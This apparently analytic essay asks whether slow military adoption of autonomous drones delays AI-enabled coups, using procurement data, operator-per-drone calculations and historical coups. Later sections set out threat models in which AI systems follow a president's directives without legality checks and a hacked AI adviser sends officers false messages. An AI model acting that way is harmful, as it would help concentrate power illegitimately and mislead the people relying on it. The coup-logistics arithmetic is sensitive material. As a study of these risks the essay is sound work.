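Finally, engineers can improve a cheap drone's software after troops receive the drone, as they do in Ukraine. An army could therefore buy drones that each need a pilot's full attention and later install software that lets them operate with much less.

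Cheap drones do little to solve the problem of reorganizing units. The Army can order thousands of drones in three days, but it still has to decide which soldiers will fly them. In September 2026 it was about to end an airborne infantry battalion's specialized drone mission, which drew on lessons from Ukraine, and return the battalion to ordinary infantry work. Four members of Congress from both parties objected, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026).

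### What the Pentagon has ordered and received

Drone Dominance is a two-year, $1.1 billion Pentagon program. In each of its four competitions, called Gauntlets, soldiers fly companies' drones on realistic missions, and the Pentagon buys from the best performers. The Pentagon initially planned to buy 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Officials hope orders will grow to 150,000 per round and the price will fall to about $3,000. They want more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

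The first round fell behind schedule. Officials said in June 2026 that they had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense found only 20,000 listed on the programme's website. By 25 August the website listed 22,320 ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Ukraine would use up the drones delivered in about a day and a half. The companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three of the eleven had finished. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China.

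In the second round, in September, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres, Harper reports, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round reached 10 kilometres. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the second round had a separate contest for long-range drones. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Its price target looks realistic, because the Marine Corps has paid roughly $2,125 each for about 8,000 drones from the company Neros, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

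The Army has an even larger plan. In November 2025, when it was buying about 50,000 drones a year, it said it would buy a million within two to three years. After that it might buy half a million to several million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Army wants to buy one million drones* (2025). It hoped to make many of them itself through its SkyFoundry initiative, which had a target of 10,000 a month by the end of September 2026 (Schere, 2025, *Army's initial sprint to produce 10,000 drones a month won't require MILCON*).

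The Army soon gave up on making the drones alone. In spring 2026 Rich Martin, a senior Army supply official, called SkyFoundry "100 percent a commercial partnership" and said that neither the Army nor the country could yet make drones on the necessary scale, according to Aviation Today's *Army’s SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has ‘Evolved’* (2026). One Army depot in Pennsylvania can now make more than 500,000 drone motors a year, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives*. That is enough for about 125,000 four-motor drones, or an eighth of the million.

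In October, Hegseth still predicted that the Pentagon would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and with millions later (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Even 200,000 would be about fifteen times the number Drone Dominance had received by late August. But if the programme reaches only half of its 2027 goal, the United States will still have acquired 100,000 small attack drones in about two years. Skeptics who expect adoption to take decades therefore can't count on a drone shortage lasting that long.

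### How many people it takes to fly one drone

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade captured Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi without any Ukrainians on the battlefield. It used ground robots with machine guns, drones carrying grenades and rifles, and drones that blew themselves up. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) reports that soldiers piloted these machines from elsewhere. Remote control kept the soldiers safe, but each of them could still have refused to take part.

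The number of people per drone varies a good deal, and the highest ratios come from exercises:

| Arrangement | People and drones | Where people have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical strike with a small drone in Ukraine | Three to six people for one drone, including the pilot, an engineer and a commander | Combat |
| Bombers of the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group, August 2026 | One operator for five drones, not counting ground crew | Combat |
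| Swarm exercise for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2021 | One operator for about 130 drones and ground robots, plus 30 simulated ones | A mock town in the United States |

The DARPA exercise is weak evidence about combat because the machines carried no live weapons and faced no real enemy. Swarms in Ukraine are much less mature.

How many drones one person can operate depends mainly on how much attention each drone needs. Suppose a flight lasts 20 minutes. A pilot who steers the whole way can fly only one drone at a time. If software handles the navigation and the final approach, and the operator needs only two minutes to choose a target, one person could in principle operate ten drones, provided they arrive at different times so that the decisions don't overlap.

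Some of the necessary software is already in use. One version of the Shrike, the drone that won the first Gauntlet, lets its operator pick a target up to a kilometre away, and terminal guidance then steers the drone to it. On a fast drone this saves the pilot less than a minute, so by itself it does little to reduce the number of operators needed per drone. Reliable automated navigation over the rest of the route would save far more time.

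Oliverio reports that the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 also includes $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", or making drones work together. That is about a quarter of the $16.9 billion requested for buying uncrewed systems, but four times the whole budget of Drone Dominance.

An army could go from one pilot per drone to one operator for every ten without fielding any weapon the Pentagon classifies as autonomous. If the operator still selected each target, the drones would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Someone watching only for the first large force of autonomous weapons could therefore miss most of the drop in the number of people needed to operate drones.

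### A force of 1,000 drones

A simple calculation shows how large that fall could be. Suppose plotters want 1,000 drones in the air at once. If each operator runs *k* drones, and each drone needs *s* support staff to charge, arm and launch it, the plotters need 1,000 × (1/*k* + *s*) people. The table assumes one support worker for every ten drones (*s* = 0.1) and an independent 1% chance that each person exposes the plot.

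| Arrangement | Operators | Support staff | Total | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people per drone | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 | Less than one in a billion |
| One person per ten drones | 100 | 100 | 200 | 13% |
| One person per hundred drones | 10 | 100 | 110 | 33% |
| Full autonomy | 0 | 100 | 100 | 37% |

In this example, going from two people per drone to one person for every ten drones removes 1,900 people, and full autonomy removes only 100 more. So 95% of the reduction happens while people still operate every drone.

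The result depends heavily on the number of support staff, and the table's figure may be too low. If every two drones needed one support worker, the four totals would be 2,500, 600, 510 and 500. Even with full autonomy, the chance that nobody exposed the plot would then be less than 1%. So skeptics have good reason to emphasize the people who keep drones working.

But plotters wouldn't need to tell all these people about the plan. A technician who charges batteries in the afternoon has no particular reason to think anyone will use the drones against the government that night. A pilot, however, sees the target on a screen and can refuse at the last moment. Raising the number of drones per operator therefore removes the people best placed to notice what is happening and stop it.

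Plotters who need fewer operators can also choose them more carefully. If they needed 2,000, they would have to rely on whoever the army had trained, including many people they had never met. A general who needed only ten could spend years promoting officers he trusted. The 1% chance of exposure would then be an overestimate for the smaller groups, and the advantage of having few operators would be larger than the table shows.

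But each operator becomes more important as the number falls. If one of the ten refuses, the plotters may lose a hundred drones unless someone else can take over the controls, compared with at most one drone if one of the 2,000 refuses.

The plotters could also use fewer people by launching the drones in waves. With two people per drone, 400 operators could fly all 1,000 drones in five waves of 200. But a coup depends on surprise, and loyal units would have time to respond between waves. Armies at war can spread their flights over a day much more easily, which is one reason Ukraine can use 9,000 drones a day without 9,000 pilots working at once.

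### The people who remain

Skeptics can reply that people still have to maintain the drones, supply them and give the orders. In a short fight, the need for maintenance is probably the weakest of these protections against a coup, because single-use drones don't need overhauls.

Suppliers may have more power than maintenance crews, because they can withdraw a service while the drones are in use. Severini describes a dispute during the war with Iran between the Pentagon and SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite network. They disagreed about which subscription the Pentagon needed to control its uncrewed munitions, and the cost of each drone doubled during the fighting. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had earlier denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in waters near Crimea. Plotters whose operators each ran a hundred drones would depend heavily on such links, which a company could cut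 off.

Relying on suppliers in this way is risky, however. Severini argues that robotic warfare moves power from citizens to the firms that make the machines. A few executives could then stop a coup that once needed thousands of soldiers, but they might instead support or even lead it. Suppliers will also lose some of their ability to interrupt an attack as drones get better at finishing one without a communications link.

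Commanders are harder to do without, because controlling a thousand drones doesn't ensure that the rest of the army will obey the plotters. Those drones would also give the plotters less of an advantage if the commanders of other units had plenty of their own.

Skeptics also reply that cheap drones would arm the people resisting a coup as well as the plotters. The Pentagon wants to supply every squad with attack drones, according to Breaking Defense. If it succeeds, a very large number of soldiers will have drones and know how to fly them. A plotter would find it much harder to gain control of all these weapons than of an automated force with a single headquarters. Civilians can buy drones too, and Ukrainians have shown that volunteers can supply an army with them.

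Severini, by contrast, expects rulers who can rely on robots instead of citizens to be much safer from popular uprisings. Governments have had to worry about desertion and mutiny because they relied on large numbers of citizens to fight for them. His forecast is about armies made up mostly of robots, but drones in 2026 still need so many pilots that mutiny remains a real danger. His argument will become stronger as each operator runs more machines.

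Drones would probably help loyal soldiers more than protesters. An ordinary commercial drone can film troops and warn a crowd, but it carries no explosives, and an army can jam it. Armies are also investing heavily in defences against drones. Newsroom America reports that these made up nearly all of the systems the Pentagon's drone office sent to Central Command in 2026. Plotters who controlled such equipment in a capital could ground most civilian drones. Loyal units with the same equipment could do a good deal to stop the plotters' drones, particularly any that needed a radio link to a distant operator.

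Even if loyal units had enough drones to resist a coup, they might not stop it quickly. Small attack drones are much better at making a place dangerous than at holding it, so each side could threaten the other's leaders and vehicles without being able to take control. Knowing this might deter some plotters. Others might expect to win by striking before loyal commanders had worked out whom to attack, and if they were wrong, the result could be a civil war.

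## Whether a coup would need an automated army

Plotters have overthrown governments with far fewer soldiers than the rest of the army could have sent against them. If a small automated force could do the same, armed forces could stay mostly human for decades and still own enough autonomous weapons for a coup. How long slow adoption protects a country therefore depends on how large an automated force the plotters would need.

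### How few soldiers a coup has needed

Forethought's claim that a few battalions can be enough for a coup depends on those battalions keeping other units from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, and some plotters have needed fewer. Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* gives figures for the Congo, Dahomey and the first of two coups in Ghana. Forethought takes its figures for Gabon and the second Ghanaian coup from De Bruin's book. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a much larger force failed in Japan.

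| Attempt | Soldiers who took part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 1936 | More than 1,000 | Held large parts of central Tokyo for about three days, then gave up |
| Congo, September 1960 | 200 | Took the capital |
| Gabon, February 1964 | About 150 | Arrested the president, who was back in office within two days |
| Ghana, February 1966 | 500, from an army of 10,000 | Overthrew the president |
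| Dahomey (now Benin), December 1967 | 60 | Removed the head of state |
| Ghana, 1981 | 10 | Overthrew the government |

Forethought counts Gabon as a successful coup, but French troops intervened and restored the president almost immediately, even though the plotters had met little resistance at home.

These small forces won because hardly anyone fought them. Davidson told Filan that a third of an army could not stage a coup if the other two thirds firmly backed the government and everyone in that majority knew it. But a tenth of the army might succeed, he said, if the rest were unsure of one another and heard no one object. Forethought lists reasons other units might hold back, including fear of bloodshed, threats to key commanders, and confusion that lasts until it is too late.

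The failures fit this explanation too. In Tokyo, senior officers were divided until the emperor ordered them to put down the uprising, after which nobody important would support the rebels. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters were much stronger than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, who convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup. According to Orbach, the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would not obey. Plotters with an automated army would have less reason to fear disobedience.

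These numbers don't apply directly to a large democracy. Most of the small coups took place in newly independent states with small armies and weak institutions. Orbach makes a similar complaint about Singh's research, in which seven of the eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. Coups were also much more common then. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* puts the rate at around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. Sixty paratroopers would not be enough to seize power in Washington, where plotters would have to deal with Congress, the courts, several police forces and many journalists.

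Even so, past coups are good evidence that the automated share of an army is a poor measure of danger. The 500 soldiers who took power in Ghana were 5% of their army, but they would be only 0.1% of an army of 500,000. Plotters need enough force to hold a few places and discourage everyone else from resisting, and that doesn't grow in proportion to the army.

### Whether soldiers would stand aside for machines

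Skeptics can reply that soldiers would be less willing to give way to machines than to other soldiers. De Bruin's research on rival security forces offers some support, although she studied only human ones. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains, presidential guards and similar forces develop their own interests. They resist coups largely because a new regime might demote or disband them.

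Soldiers who watched machines seize the capital would have a similar fear, because the plotters would have just shown that they could manage without soldiers. The plotters could promise to keep the army, but soldiers would have little reason to believe them, and Forethought itself expects that a successful coup leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. Soldiers also stay out of coups partly because they dislike firing on their comrades, and that reluctance wouldn't stop them from shooting down drones.

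Singh's coordination game illustrates how much this might matter. A loyal commander might join a coup if he thought the chance of the rest of the army joining was above two thirds. If he expected the plotters to replace him later, being on their side might be worth only half as much to him, and he would then join only if the chance were above four fifths. If he saw nothing to gain from their victory, he would join only if he was certain that everyone else would.

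Plotters with their own machines only need an army commander to keep his soldiers in barracks, not to join the coup. He might do so even if he hated the coup, because fighting a force that doesn't tire or hesitate could get his soldiers killed without stopping it. To resist, he would also have to recognize that a coup was happening. If a president used machines that already guarded government buildings, the first hours might look like ordinary security work.

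Resistance could also be very destructive. The presence of a rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war. If the machines filled that role, soldiers might have to start a war in their own capital to stop the coup. Fear of such a war would deter some plotters, but it would also give some loyal commanders a reason to do nothing.

### What a partly automated force could do

Automating a single task can matter more than the share of an army that is autonomous. In Seoul in 2024, a colonel delayed the troops sent to the National Assembly by refusing to clear their helicopters. If software had handled the clearances and followed instructions, the troops would probably have arrived sooner, even though the army would still have been almost entirely human.

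Plotters could also benefit from machines that do no fighting. Forethought notes that a head of state might be able to stop military AI systems from opposing a coup even if he could not make them carry it out. Soldiers resisting the coup who relied on those systems for transport, communications or air defence would then find it harder to respond. The machines would need much less capability for this than for holding a building, so it could become possible earlier.

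Counting people can also understate how much force the machines provide. Ukraine's drone branch accounts for a far larger share of the military's hits on enemy targets than of its personnel. Human pilots control most of its drones, so it is not an automated force, but an autonomous branch of the same size might be just as powerful.

Firepower alone is not much use for governing a city. A partly automated force that could destroy vehicles but not search a building or arrest anyone would still need soldiers or police for those tasks. Partial automation therefore reduces the number of people who must agree to take part in a coup, perhaps to a few hundred, but the plotters would still have to trust every one of them.

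### Guards, police and interior ministries

A presidential guard may become largely automated before an army does, because it is small and would need far fewer machines. Five hundred autonomous weapons would be equal to 0.1% of the personnel in an army of 500,000 but 25% of those in a guard of 2,000. The guard would also have less to reorganize, and it usually works in a few places, where engineers can map the ground and provide reliable radio links.

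Rulers also have a political reason to automate crowd control first. Baynham observes that armies are reluctant to coerce a government's domestic opponents, because officers regard external defence as their main job. The 1967 coup in Dahomey began with this reluctance. General Christophe Soglo had tried to use army units to break strikes, and Major Kouandété, who disliked such work, used his own unit to depose him. A ruler who feared a similar coup would gain more from crowd-control machines than from anti-tank ones.

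The Duck of Minerva post *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016) pointed out that the debate over autonomous weapons focused on war, and considered how authoritarian governments might use them to repress their own people and stay in power.

However, creating a new security force can endanger a ruler. De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a government creates one, although she could not rule out that rulers create such forces because they already expect a coup. The Strategy Bridge reports that the risk rose after governments created popular militias and intelligence services. De Bruin found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. If officers reacted to machines in the same way, an automated guard might provoke less resentment than an automated militia. But a presidential guard is not reliable protection,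 since Ghanaian soldiers overthrew their president in 1966 after he had created one.

Police seem harder to automate than guards. Officers deal with strangers in unpredictable situations, and most of their work depends on judging what people intend. A police machine that had to distinguish a protester from a commuter would need judgment that autonomous drones mostly lacked in 2026. A government that only wanted to keep everyone off a street could use machines with much less judgment.

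Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, covers neither American police forces nor other countries' guards, so it would do little to slow their adoption of these weapons. Congress's control over budgets and the Pentagon's slow purchasing system would do little to slow it either. The Pentagon's slow adoption of weapons is therefore poor evidence about how quickly a small state could import finished machines for its ruler's guard, and most coups have happened in small states with weak institutions.

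Davidson is particularly worried about countries that are already autocratic. He told Filan that China and Russia face a very large long-term risk of an executive coup because their leaders start from such a strong position, though in China "cementing the existing system" might be a more accurate description. Suppliers of advanced AI could refuse to sell to governments like these, or sell them only systems that won't help centralize power. Davidson thought refusing would only delay the problem, since China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies.

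### An illustration of the timing

How long slow adoption would delay a coup depends on what share of the force must be autonomous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that autonomous weapons make up 0.1% of a force and their share doubles every *D* years. The share would then reach *S* percent after *D* × log₂(*S*/0.1) years. Reaching 2% would take about 4.3 doublings, and reaching 50% would take about 9.

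| Time for the share to double | Years to pass 2% | Years to pass 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 4.3 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 8.6 | 17.9 | 9.3 |
| 3 years | 13.0 | 26.9 | 13.9 |

These times are counted from when the force reaches 0.1%, which also takes time. The LUCAS attack drone took less than a year, the Pentagon's fast track allows five, and the Pentagon's largest programmes have averaged eleven. If the force took one, five or eleven years to reach 0.1% and then doubled yearly, it would reach 2% about 5, 9 or 15 years from now, and 50% about 10, 14 or 20 years from now.

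The doubling time affects the result most. Lengthening it from six months to three years adds almost 11 years to the time needed to pass 2%, and more than 22 years to the time needed to pass 50%. Moving the start from one year away to eleven adds ten years in either case. The choice of threshold matters more if skeptics are right that adoption is slow. Raising the necessary share from 2% to 50% adds less than five years if the share doubles yearly, but almost fourteen if it doubles every three years.

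The share of the force that plotters need also determines how easy it is to defend a delay of more than twenty years. If they need half, slow growth is enough, because reaching that share with a three-year doubling time takes almost 27 years, even without an initial wait. If they need only 2%, the delay exceeds twenty years only with an eleven-year wait followed by the slowest growth in the table.

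There is evidence for both fast and slow growth. The Pentagon's plans for small attack drones imply a doubling time of well under a year, but deliveries fell behind, and most of the drones need pilots. The U.S. Army has also long failed to make teamwork between helicopters and drones routine, which supports skeptics of fast growth.

Real adoption would also be uneven, and growth usually slows as a technology spreads. On an S-shaped curve that starts out doubling every year, the share still passes 2% after about 4.3 years but takes ten years to reach 50%, compared with nine if the doubling continued. A sudden jump would matter more. If an army already owned thousands of remotely operated drones, one software update might let the drones select their own targets, and the share could pass 2% in weeks.

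Small forces would reach any given share sooner. The guard of 2,000 with 500 autonomous weapons starts at 25%, so it needs only one doubling to become half autonomous. Passing a threshold would mean only that a shortage of machines no longer prevented a coup. Plotters would still have to gain control of the machines and stop everyone else from intervening.

### Executive coups that begin in the civil service

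A leader who already holds office might not need an automated army until late in a coup. Forethought argues that AI loyal to such a leader could greatly increase the state's power over citizens through surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of political opponents. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to prioritize his directives, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts let him continue.

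Davidson told Filan that leaders who try to remove the checks on their power today are constrained by the people who work for them. They have to justify each step in terms supporters can accept, and some officials will refuse to carry out really awful surveillance. AI systems that replaced these officials would be far less likely to refuse. An AI used by opponents would not be a full substitute for the government's system, because it would lack that system's legal authority even if it gave very good advice.

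Slow adoption of autonomous weapons would not delay the automation of officials' work. Offices can adopt software without waiting for anything to be manufactured, as the Pentagon has done with commercial AI models. But those models mostly assist officials who can still refuse an order, and replacing the officials would take much longer than giving them access to the models.

Some evidence suggests that AI can be persuasive. Davidson recalled a study, which Filan attributed to the University of Zurich, in which AI wrote tailored arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. As Davidson remembered it, the AI ranked close to the top 1% of human commenters for persuasiveness. Filan thought the study would probably never appear in a journal because the researchers had broken the forum's rule against AI posing as people. Changing one person's mind on a forum is much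 easier than winning an election against opponents who have similar tools. Davidson expected AI to improve at political strategy later than at persuasion, because developers have few ways to quickly show an AI whether a political plan worked.

AI could also weaken the pressure on leaders to treat citizens well. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason. Widespread job losses could add to the danger by causing political upheaval, which researchers have linked to both coups and the gradual removal of checks on leaders.

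Davidson thought it was "a lot less clear" that an executive coup would succeed if the leader's only advantage was exclusive access to the best AI. The most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems throughout the government and the army. Slow military adoption would still make the last steps of the coup harder. In his account, a president with a robot army can use it to send protesters home instead of having to ask soldiers who may refuse.

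Slow adoption of autonomous weapons protects people mainly if the leader eventually needs force. President Yoon needed troops at once, and their reluctance helped to defeat him. A more patient leader might never give soldiers a clear order to refuse. If he won elections with AI-written propaganda and removed his rivals through selective prosecutions, each step might look legal, and soldiers who respected the law would have no obvious reason to intervene.

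### Advice that sways officers

AI could help officers stage a coup with an entirely human army. In Forethought's scenario, the armed forces have several AI advisers, but most personnel use the most capable one, so a single false message from that adviser, once hacked, reaches most of them. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, such a message could be more effective than seizing a radio station, because it would come from a source they consult every day.

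Officers could still check what they heard. The Turkish plotters of 2016 could broadcast on television, but the president reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that no side in a modern country can silence the other completely, so each has to compete to convince people that it is winning. A hacked AI adviser would be one source among many, and a call to a trusted colleague might show that its information was false. AI could also help loyal commanders by quickly showing them how few units had joined the coup.

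How much protection this gives depends on how critically officers treat the advice. War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, published an argument that the armed forces have unrealistic assumptions about how people will think when they work with advanced AI. People feel uncomfortable when their actions don't match their beliefs, and they may deal with this honestly at first but eventually deceive themselves. An officer who had followed an AI adviser for months despite some doubts might explain away a new doubt too.

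An army may also find it hard to inspect or replace the software. Severini argues that planning tools such as Project Maven are difficult to change without their developers, and that the companies increasingly hold the knowledge needed to audit them. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several providers. That would help only if officers used more than one, and in Forethought's scenario they did not.

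Slow adoption of autonomous weapons gives no direct protection against false advice, because armies adopt decision-support software much faster. But it keeps the plotters dependent on human soldiers, any of whom might learn the truth and change sides. An automated force acting on a false order might continue until someone with the authority to stop it intervened.

### A private or personal force

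Plotters who can't use the state's weapons might try to build their own. Forethought suggests that a head of state or senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to create a personal guard, particularly through programmes with less oversight than ordinary purchases. Davidson described a more extreme version to Filan, in which a leader sets up automated factories as a military research project whose products never enter the regular forces. He said this would depend heavily on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do with little physical infrastructure.

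A company could also build such a force, but Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to start secretly making weapons than to expand openly into many industries first. Governments might respond slowly to open expansion. Antitrust cases often take years, American law allows a monopoly that doesn't behave anticompetitively, and executives can hide a business's size by dividing it among subsidiaries and allies.

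There are few precedents for a company staging a coup with its own weapons. American companies helped to arrange coups in poor countries, most famously in the "banana republics" of Central America, but they relied on local soldiers. Davidson did not know of any arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over its home country. He reasoned that the weapons needed soldiers, whom the army trained and who were committed to the law, and that no single company made everything an army used. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, but the second would remain unless one or two AI companies came to design most military systems.

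Slow adoption by the state would not stop anyone from building a private force, and it would leave the army with fewer machines to use against that force. But once the force came into the open, it would face a large human army that had tanks and aircraft and a strong reason to resist. Its builders would have to defeat that army or frighten it into staying out of the fight.

A private force came close to this test in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, sent his men towards Moscow and then called them off. He could not be sure what the army would do if they reached the capital. A company that used machines instead of human fighters would not have to worry about desertion, but it would know just as little about the army's intentions.
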